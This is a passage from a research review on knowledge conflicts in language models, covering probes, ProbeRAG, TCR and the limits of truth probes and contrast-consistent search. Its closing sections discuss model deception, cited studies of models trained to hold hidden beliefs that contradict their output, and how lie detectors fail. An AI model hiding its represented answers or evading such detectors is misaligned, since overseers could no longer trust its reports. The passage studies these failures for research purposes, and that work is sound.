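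Zeng trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the response would obey the instruction with priority, the other one or neither. The probes' performance rose steeply until about layer 10, and the area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.89 for every kind of conflict. The workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?* concludes that the model encodes conflicts early even when its output ignores the intended priority. However, every prompt contained a conflict, so the probes never had to distinguish prompts with a conflict from prompts without one. Like the source probes for documents, they predicted the outcome, and they could do this even if the model didn't represent the two instructions as incompatible.

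Some outcomes are also predictable from the kind of instruction alone. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A classifier given only the pair, the phrasing and which instruction was in the system prompt predicted the outcome with 80% balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight. A probe on the model's activations reached 97%, so it used information beyond what the classifier was given.

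Zeng has more direct evidence of competition between the instructions. For the first word of each response, he added up how much the attention heads raised or lowered its score using each instruction's tokens. If A is the total for the system prompt's instruction and B the total for the user's, then

share of A = A / (A + B)

Zeng counts the model as detecting the conflict when the two shares have opposite signs, which happened in 25.6% of these prompts. But two instructions can push a word's score in opposite directions without any component representing that they are incompatible. The shares are also an unreliable measure of which instruction won. If A = 1 and B = −3, the share of A is −0.5 and the share of B is 1.5, so the user's instruction appears to win even though it lowered the word's score.

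The workshop abstract gives 17% instead of 25.6% and notes that this is close to the rate at which models acknowledged such conflicts in an earlier study of written responses. Even identical rates wouldn't show that the model acknowledges the conflicts it encodes, because the signal and the acknowledgements could occur on different prompts.

Steering shows that a readable signal has little control over which instruction the model prioritizes. Zeng's direction made the model follow instructions from any role more often, and random directions sometimes had similar effects. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did better by averaging four probe directions, which raised obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% of usable responses on four of their pairs. A direction that separated the outcomes better raised it only to 15.6%.

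In conflicts between instructions, as in conflicts between a document and a remembered answer, researchers can predict the outcome from activations before the response starts. But both instructions are in the prompt, and neither is true or false, so finding the losing one in the activations wouldn't show that a model retains something it learned in training.

### Marking a conflict to make the model comply

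A developer who can detect a conflict could warn the reader about it, but ProbeRAG, the system in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, uses this ability to make the model follow the document more closely. It has GPT-4o split the retrieved text into single statements and keeps those most similar to the question. It then runs each statement through the answering model, and a probe uses the activations to classify the statement as agreeing or conflicting with what the model learned. ProbeRAG puts special markers around the conflicting statements and gives them to the model along with the rest of the text.

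The markers work together with fine-tuning, which trains the model to attend to the marked statements:

loss = (1 − λ)·answer loss + λ·average(1 − α)

Here α is the attention from a later token to a token in a marked statement, so the second term shrinks as attention rises. Accuracy was highest with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Above 0.3, attention to the marked statements kept rising but accuracy fell.

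These are the exact-match scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FaithEval and on the single-step questions in ConFiQA, a benchmark whose passages contain altered facts:

| Version | FaithEval | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Document, no intervention | 53.1% | 49.0% |
| ProbeRAG without the conflict probe | 47.6% | 86.4% |
| Full ProbeRAG | 64.4% | 91.7% |

On ConFiQA, most of the improvement remains without the probe, probably because the model was fine-tuned on other ConFiQA questions. The probe matters more on FaithEval, where the F1 score, which credits partly correct answers, was 74.4 with the trained probe and 61.7 with no probe. Accurate marking seems to explain the gain, since a probe that marked statements at random scored 60.3.

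ConFiQA counts the passage's answer as correct, which explains the 1.3% score without a document. Given the passage about London, ProbeRAG would ideally flag the false sentence because it contradicts the model's memory, and then make the model more likely to answer "London". This is useful when a document corrects outdated knowledge, but when the document is wrong, it makes an error more likely by using a signal that could have warned the reader. The probe cannot distinguish between the two cases.

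### Conflict scores that only the model receives

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TCR, a system meant to make the handling of conflicts transparent. TCR scores how closely the document matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and how likely the model is to be able to answer from memory. Small networks turn these scores into vectors, which TCR places before the prompt along with 20 trained vectors. The answering model's weights stay unchanged.

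The first two scores come from separate text encoders, trained on statements paired with paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences. They don't depend on what the answering model has learned, so two models that learned different capitals for France would get the same scores for the passage about London. The question "What is the capital of France?" also contains no claim that the passage could contradict. Only the third score concerns what the model has learned, and it estimates whether the model can answer, without identifying the answer.

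TCR detected conflicts in Ye and colleagues' own test set with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 79.1 for the best earlier method. On Natural Questions, with one web page per question, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 54.8% with TCR and 51.2% with the best alternative. Models replaced their remembered answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the third score was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7.

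It is unclear whether TCR helps models resist misleading documents. The abstract reports that TCR cuts the rate at which such documents override the model's answer by 29.3 percentage points. But in the results for Llama-3-8B, the measure labelled as that rate rises from 19.5 to 61.9, although lower is supposed to be better. The label may be reversed, since the paper treats a fall in this measure as harmful in its ablation tests. Elsewhere, though, it presents having the lowest value as a strength of one version of TCR, when that version has one of the highest.

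TCR is transparent mainly to developers, who can inspect its scores. The scores agree fairly well with human judgements (an average correlation of 0.69 on 300 questions), but readers get an ordinary answer. Showing readers these scores, or the statements that ProbeRAG marks, would warn them of conflicts.

A warning would need a more accurate detector, though. ProbeRAG's probe for Llama is about 87% accurate on FaithEval. Suppose it detects 87% of conflicting statements and wrongly flags 13% of the others, and that 5 in every 100 retrieved statements conflict with the model's memory. For every 100 statements, it would flag about 4 that conflict and 12 that don't, so roughly three in four warnings would be false. Such mistakes matter less in ProbeRAG, because a false flag only draws extra attention to a statement that agrees with the model's memory.

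## What a gap between stated and represented answers would mean

Even a flawless readout of "Paris" from the activations of a model writing "London" would have several possible explanations. The model might be misreporting, writing "London" even though its activations mark Paris as the true capital. It might be answering from the passage, as though the user had asked "What is the capital of France, according to this text?", in which case "London" is correct. It might have two competing candidates and output the stronger one, with nothing in the activations marking either as true. Or it might have provisionally accepted the passage, treating London as the capital for as long as the passage is in the prompt and keeping "Paris" only as an association or a fallback.

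### What would tell these explanations apart

Researchers could ask the model whether the passage is right, ask about something that follows from the answer, or label the passage as fiction before asking for the capital. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | "Is the passage right?" | "In which city does the French president work?" | "What is the capital of France?", after the passage labelled as fiction |
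|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | "Yes" or "no", depending on why it misreports | "London" or "Paris", for the same reason | "Paris", unless the reason for misreporting remains |
| Answering from the passage | "No" | "Paris", unless the question also seems to be about the text | "London" if the question still seems to be about the text, otherwise "Paris" |
| Competing candidates | Varies with the wording | Varies, and may not fit the answer about the capital | "London" less often |
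| Provisional acceptance | "Yes" | "London" | "Paris" |

Asking the model whether the passage is right is the best way to tell whether it is answering from the passage or provisionally accepting it. If the model has competing candidate answers, its responses would be inconsistent. For example, it might call the passage right but place the president in Paris. The question about the president needs the same control as the one about the ambassador, which is a passage with an invented fact about an unfamiliar country.

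Misreporting is the hardest to test this way, because a model that kept up a false answer would reply "yes" and "London", just like a model that had accepted the passage. Only the activations could distinguish the two, so the case for misreporting depends on truth probes, which test whether the model represents Paris or London as true.

A follow-up question may also create the judgement it is meant to detect, and so might asking models directly about conflicting roles. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their own method, since asking Gemma a question may change the role it is playing and therefore the ratings. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue more generally in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model can base its response on anything in the prompt, so clever prompting alone can't reveal what it would hold true independently of the prompt.

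### Experiments that resemble these tests

Jeripity Venkata's warning that the document might contain errors is close to asking whether the passage is right. With the warning, GPT-5.5 almost never adopted the false sentence, as we would expect if it had been answering from the passage without accepting it. But the warning could also lead a model that had accepted the passage to stop accepting it, so the result doesn't rule out provisional acceptance.

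Schouten and colleagues compared a model's output with its activations when the prompt denied something the model had probably learned. They trained probes and also measured the probability Llama2-7B gave to "correct" rather than "incorrect" when judging an answer to a science question. For answers that the premises supported, the average was 0.50 without premises, 0.61 when the prompt affirmed the premises, and 0.52 when it called them incorrect. Llama's output mostly followed the denial, with a stated-premise error of 0.31 and an own-judgement error of 1.11. The logistic-regression probe trained without premises showed the same pattern.

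The output and the activations responded to the denied premises in much the same way. This counts somewhat against misreporting, which predicts that the output follows the text while the activations keep to the model's own assessment. It doesn't distinguish provisional acceptance from answering according to the text. Unrelated premises also moved the output's rating about 0.9 times as much as relevant ones did, so the tests in the table would need a control with an irrelevant passage.

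In a partial counterpart to the fiction test, Lampinen and colleagues found that stories changed Gemma's ratings much less than earnest conversations did. Provisional acceptance predicts this difference, but so does the role-playing explanation they favour.

### Negation and the other things a truth probe might learn

The case for misreporting relies on truth probes, so problems with the probes weaken it. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method by rebuilding the probes for LLaMA 30B, an open model, using simple statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. Probes trained on the other subjects correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science.

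Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the science statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy dropped to 37–41%, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, and would score about 18%. The actual probes evidently responded to "not" somewhat, but far too little to track truth. Accuracy rose only to 53–60% when they added all the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

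This failure may be fixable. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the direction that works with or without negation became the stronger one in the middle layers, but Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last layer and two others near the top. Their conceptual objection is harder to answer. A supervised probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. Many other properties coincide with truth on those statements, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X".

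In the Paris example, an unchanged probe rating after the false passage might not show misreporting. The probe may be detecting what textbooks say or what most people believe, and both still favour Paris. Such a probe would keep rating Paris higher even if the model had accepted the passage and was treating London as the capital.

Levinstein and Herrmann also describe someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. A probe can use a model's activations in the same way. If researchers trained one only on runs with false passages, where the answer the passage contradicts is always the true one, it could learn to detect "the passage contradicts this" and report it as "true". Training it on accurate passages as well would prevent this, because the answers those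 passages contradict are false.

### Probes that find whatever stands out

One way to avoid depending on labels is to look for something in the activations that behaves like knowledge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS, for this purpose. It gives a model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and trains a probe to assign probabilities p(yes) and p(no) that are consistent and confident. For each question, training minimises

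[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either is 0. The probe is trained without labels showing which answer is correct.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy this objective perfectly by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe can set p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every question that contains the word "cat", and the reverse for all others. Both terms of the objective are then zero, even though the probe's output depends only on whether the word is present, not on which answer is correct.

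The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of the prompt. Many CCS probes learned to separate the two words perfectly, while their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. Two other unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also picked out the words.

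A more realistic prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and added her opinion of each review, which was random. The unsupervised probes predicted her opinion accurately but not the review's sentiment. In another experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answers for texts about companies that she had not yet classified.

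A false document resembles Alice's opinion, since both put a prominent, confident answer in the prompt. A probe that detects whatever stands out might therefore output "London", regardless of what else the activations contained. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar when they tried CCS on Gemma. CCS usually beat chance when there was no earlier conversation, but after a long conversation it usually did worse than chance on questions relevant to that conversation.

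Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know whether their probes tracked Alice's opinion itself. In the film-review prompts, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. A plot of the activations also separated positive from negative reviews, though less clearly than it separated Alice's two opinions. The information about the reviews was therefore present even though the unsupervised methods missed it, and probes trained on labels worked well in all the experiments.

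Supporters of unsupervised methods reply that a model may have only a few features that behave like knowledge, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many people, political groups and cultures believe, and each of those sets of beliefs could be consistent. A model reading the passage about London could likewise represent the author's beliefs as well as any assessment of its own.

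### What would make a representation a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann think some critics are wrong to reject the search for beliefs altogether on the grounds that a language model only predicts which word comes next. An investor may care only about profit, but she still forms beliefs about companies because those beliefs help her make money. Tracking what is true could similarly help a model predict text, so experiments are needed to find out whether models do it.

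*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, and the pair's earlier experiments showed why neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself. The original probes scored well on accuracy until they were tested on negated sentences. CCS aims at a form of coherence, but its accuracy on LLaMA 30B was between 50% and 57%, and in two of the three layers it had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation.

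Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting an unfamiliar language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. The capital of France is a suitable test item because the model should know it.

A readout is coherent if its ratings of related statements fit together. If it rates "The capital of France is Paris" as true after the false passage, it should rate "The capital of France is not Paris" as false, and rewording a sentence should not change its rating. The rating of a combined statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France and Proust was a French author", should also fit the ratings of its parts. A readout that only associates "Paris" with "France" would probably rate the negated sentence as true too, because it contains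 both words.

Uniformity means that the same readout works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a direction whose meaning reverses between subjects doesn't count as the same readout. By this standard, the probe that Lampinen and colleagues used doesn't read a uniform belief representation after the chakra conversation, because it still worked for general facts but reversed for chakras. However, Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A more complicated representation might still track truth, and researchers might learn to predict where it appears.

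Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output, in the way one would expect of a belief. In one example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper in the rain. If researchers shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

This criterion is especially hard to meet when a model writes "London", because that output gives no sign that the model used "Paris". Researchers would need another output that depends on the representation. For instance, with the passage still in the prompt, they could shift the activation for "The capital of France is Paris" towards "false" and check whether the model stops placing the president in Paris. A probe's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that this will work, since even Jayabahu's perfectly accurate probe gave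 a direction that barely affected the answers.

Even if a represented answer passed the test for use, that wouldn't show that the model was misreporting it either. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceptive system as much as a truthful one, so researchers also need to know what the system uses them for.

### Accepting a passage for the length of a prompt

The four criteria concern beliefs at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change as it reads, though they allow that it may update them temporarily on information in the prompt. That would be provisional acceptance. The standard rule for updating is conditionalisation, in which the new probability of any claim is its old probability given the evidence E:

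P_new(claim) = P_old(claim | E)

The result depends on what counts as the evidence E. If the model treats "London is the capital of France" as the evidence, the new probability of London is 1. If the evidence is only that a passage makes this claim, London should remain very unlikely. Suppose its old probability is one in a million, and a passage would name London 90% of the time if London were the capital and 0.1% of the time if it weren't. The passage then multiplies the odds by 900, which raises the probability of London to only about 0.09%.

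If a probe's truth rating reversed after a single unsupported sentence, either the model had treated the sentence as established fact or the probe was measuring something else, such as what the text supports. A simple experiment could attribute the same sentence to an encyclopedia, an anonymous comment and a known hoax. If the model treats the sentence as evidence, the rating should change most when the source is the encyclopedia.

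### When no document is involved

Models also show a gap between activations and output when the prompt contains no document. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured it with three open models and questions about four kinds of factual relation, which gives 12 combinations. For each question, it scored candidate answers in several ways and calculated

K = share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

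If a question has one correct candidate and four wrong ones, and the correct one outscores three of them, K is 0.75. The internal score came from a probe on the model's activations, and the external scores came from its output. The best external score was P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a candidate answer is correct.

The internal score gave a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations. The average difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. A stricter measure, which counts only full knowledge of a question, was also higher with the internal score. Llama's gap was small because P(True) did well. When asked whether an answer was correct, Llama could often recognise a correct one that it was unlikely to produce, so this question brought out much of what its ordinary answers missed. The same approach would work for knowledge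 conflicts, by asking a model whether "Paris" is correct with the false passage still in the prompt.

However, the gap in *Inside-Out* differs from one that a document produces, because a question about a fact has only one natural interpretation when there is no document. In that case, a model that doesn't give the correct answer its activations favour has failed to express it. After the passage about London, "What is the capital of France?" can also be a question about the text, and if it is, answering "London" isn't a failure.

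The two kinds of study also use different questions. *Inside-Out* looks for correct answers that a model's output ranks too low. Careful studies of knowledge conflicts keep only questions that the model answers reliably without a document, and a gap of the *Inside-Out* kind should be smallest on those questions. The *Inside-Out* results show that activations can contain more about an answer than the output reveals. This makes it more plausible that a model retains "Paris", but doesn't show that it does so when a passage contradicts that answer.

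### Following a document and deceiving a reader

A model can give a false answer without lying, even if it would otherwise have given a true one, just as a translator can accurately translate a false sentence without lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In that dataset, a reply counts as a lie only if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. A model that writes "London" after the passage meets the second condition, but the prompt didn't tell it to deceive.

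Farquhar and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a model is dishonest if its output contradicts knowledge encoded in it. By that standard, writing "London" is dishonest even if the user asked for the passage's answer, so the definition doesn't separate deception from following instructions. To deceive, a model must also give the answer because it creates a false impression in the reader. One could test for this by changing only what the reader already knows, while keeping the passage and question the same. A model that is following the document should write "London" even for a reader who says the passage is false and just wants to know which city it names.

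Models can also deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models do this reliably. A gap between the stated answer and the represented one is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deception.

There are still good reasons to treat such a gap as a warning. To deceive someone with a falsehood, a model has to represent one answer as true while writing another. If it does this whenever a document contradicts it, it already has the main ability such deception needs. Minder and colleagues' switch between memory and the document suggests that the mechanism can be simple, and models often don't mention conflicts unless asked. Someone who asks a factual question may not know that a search tool has added a false passage to the prompt, and will be misled whether or not the model intended it.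 On this view, documents are an easy and repeatable way to study how output separates from what the model represents as true, before this happens somewhere more dangerous.

This argument is convincing about ability but much weaker about whether a model tends to deceive, because an honest model that answers from the passage would show the same gap. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of deceptive models and 90% of honest ones would show it, and that a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive before the test. Finding the gap raises that chance only to about 10.5%. Any test result that is about as common in honest models as in deceptive ones has this weakness.

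Signals of lying also transfer poorly from one setting to another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and confirmed these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On those models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the reasoning still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This was partly because the method of confirming the beliefs favoured ones visible in the reasoning.

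von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar weaknesses when models played characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models, and many failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. The corresponding test for documents is to compare "Paris" with "London" after the same passage. Comparing runs with and without the passage is easier, but it lets a probe succeed just by detecting that the prompt has changed.

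Researchers could better look for misreporting in cases where a model gives the document's answer even though the prompt asks for its own. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick did this more than half the time in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Both models are open, so researchers could read their activations during these runs. Provisional acceptance or a failure to follow the instruction could also explain the answers, but the instruction rules out the explanation that the user asked only what the passage states.
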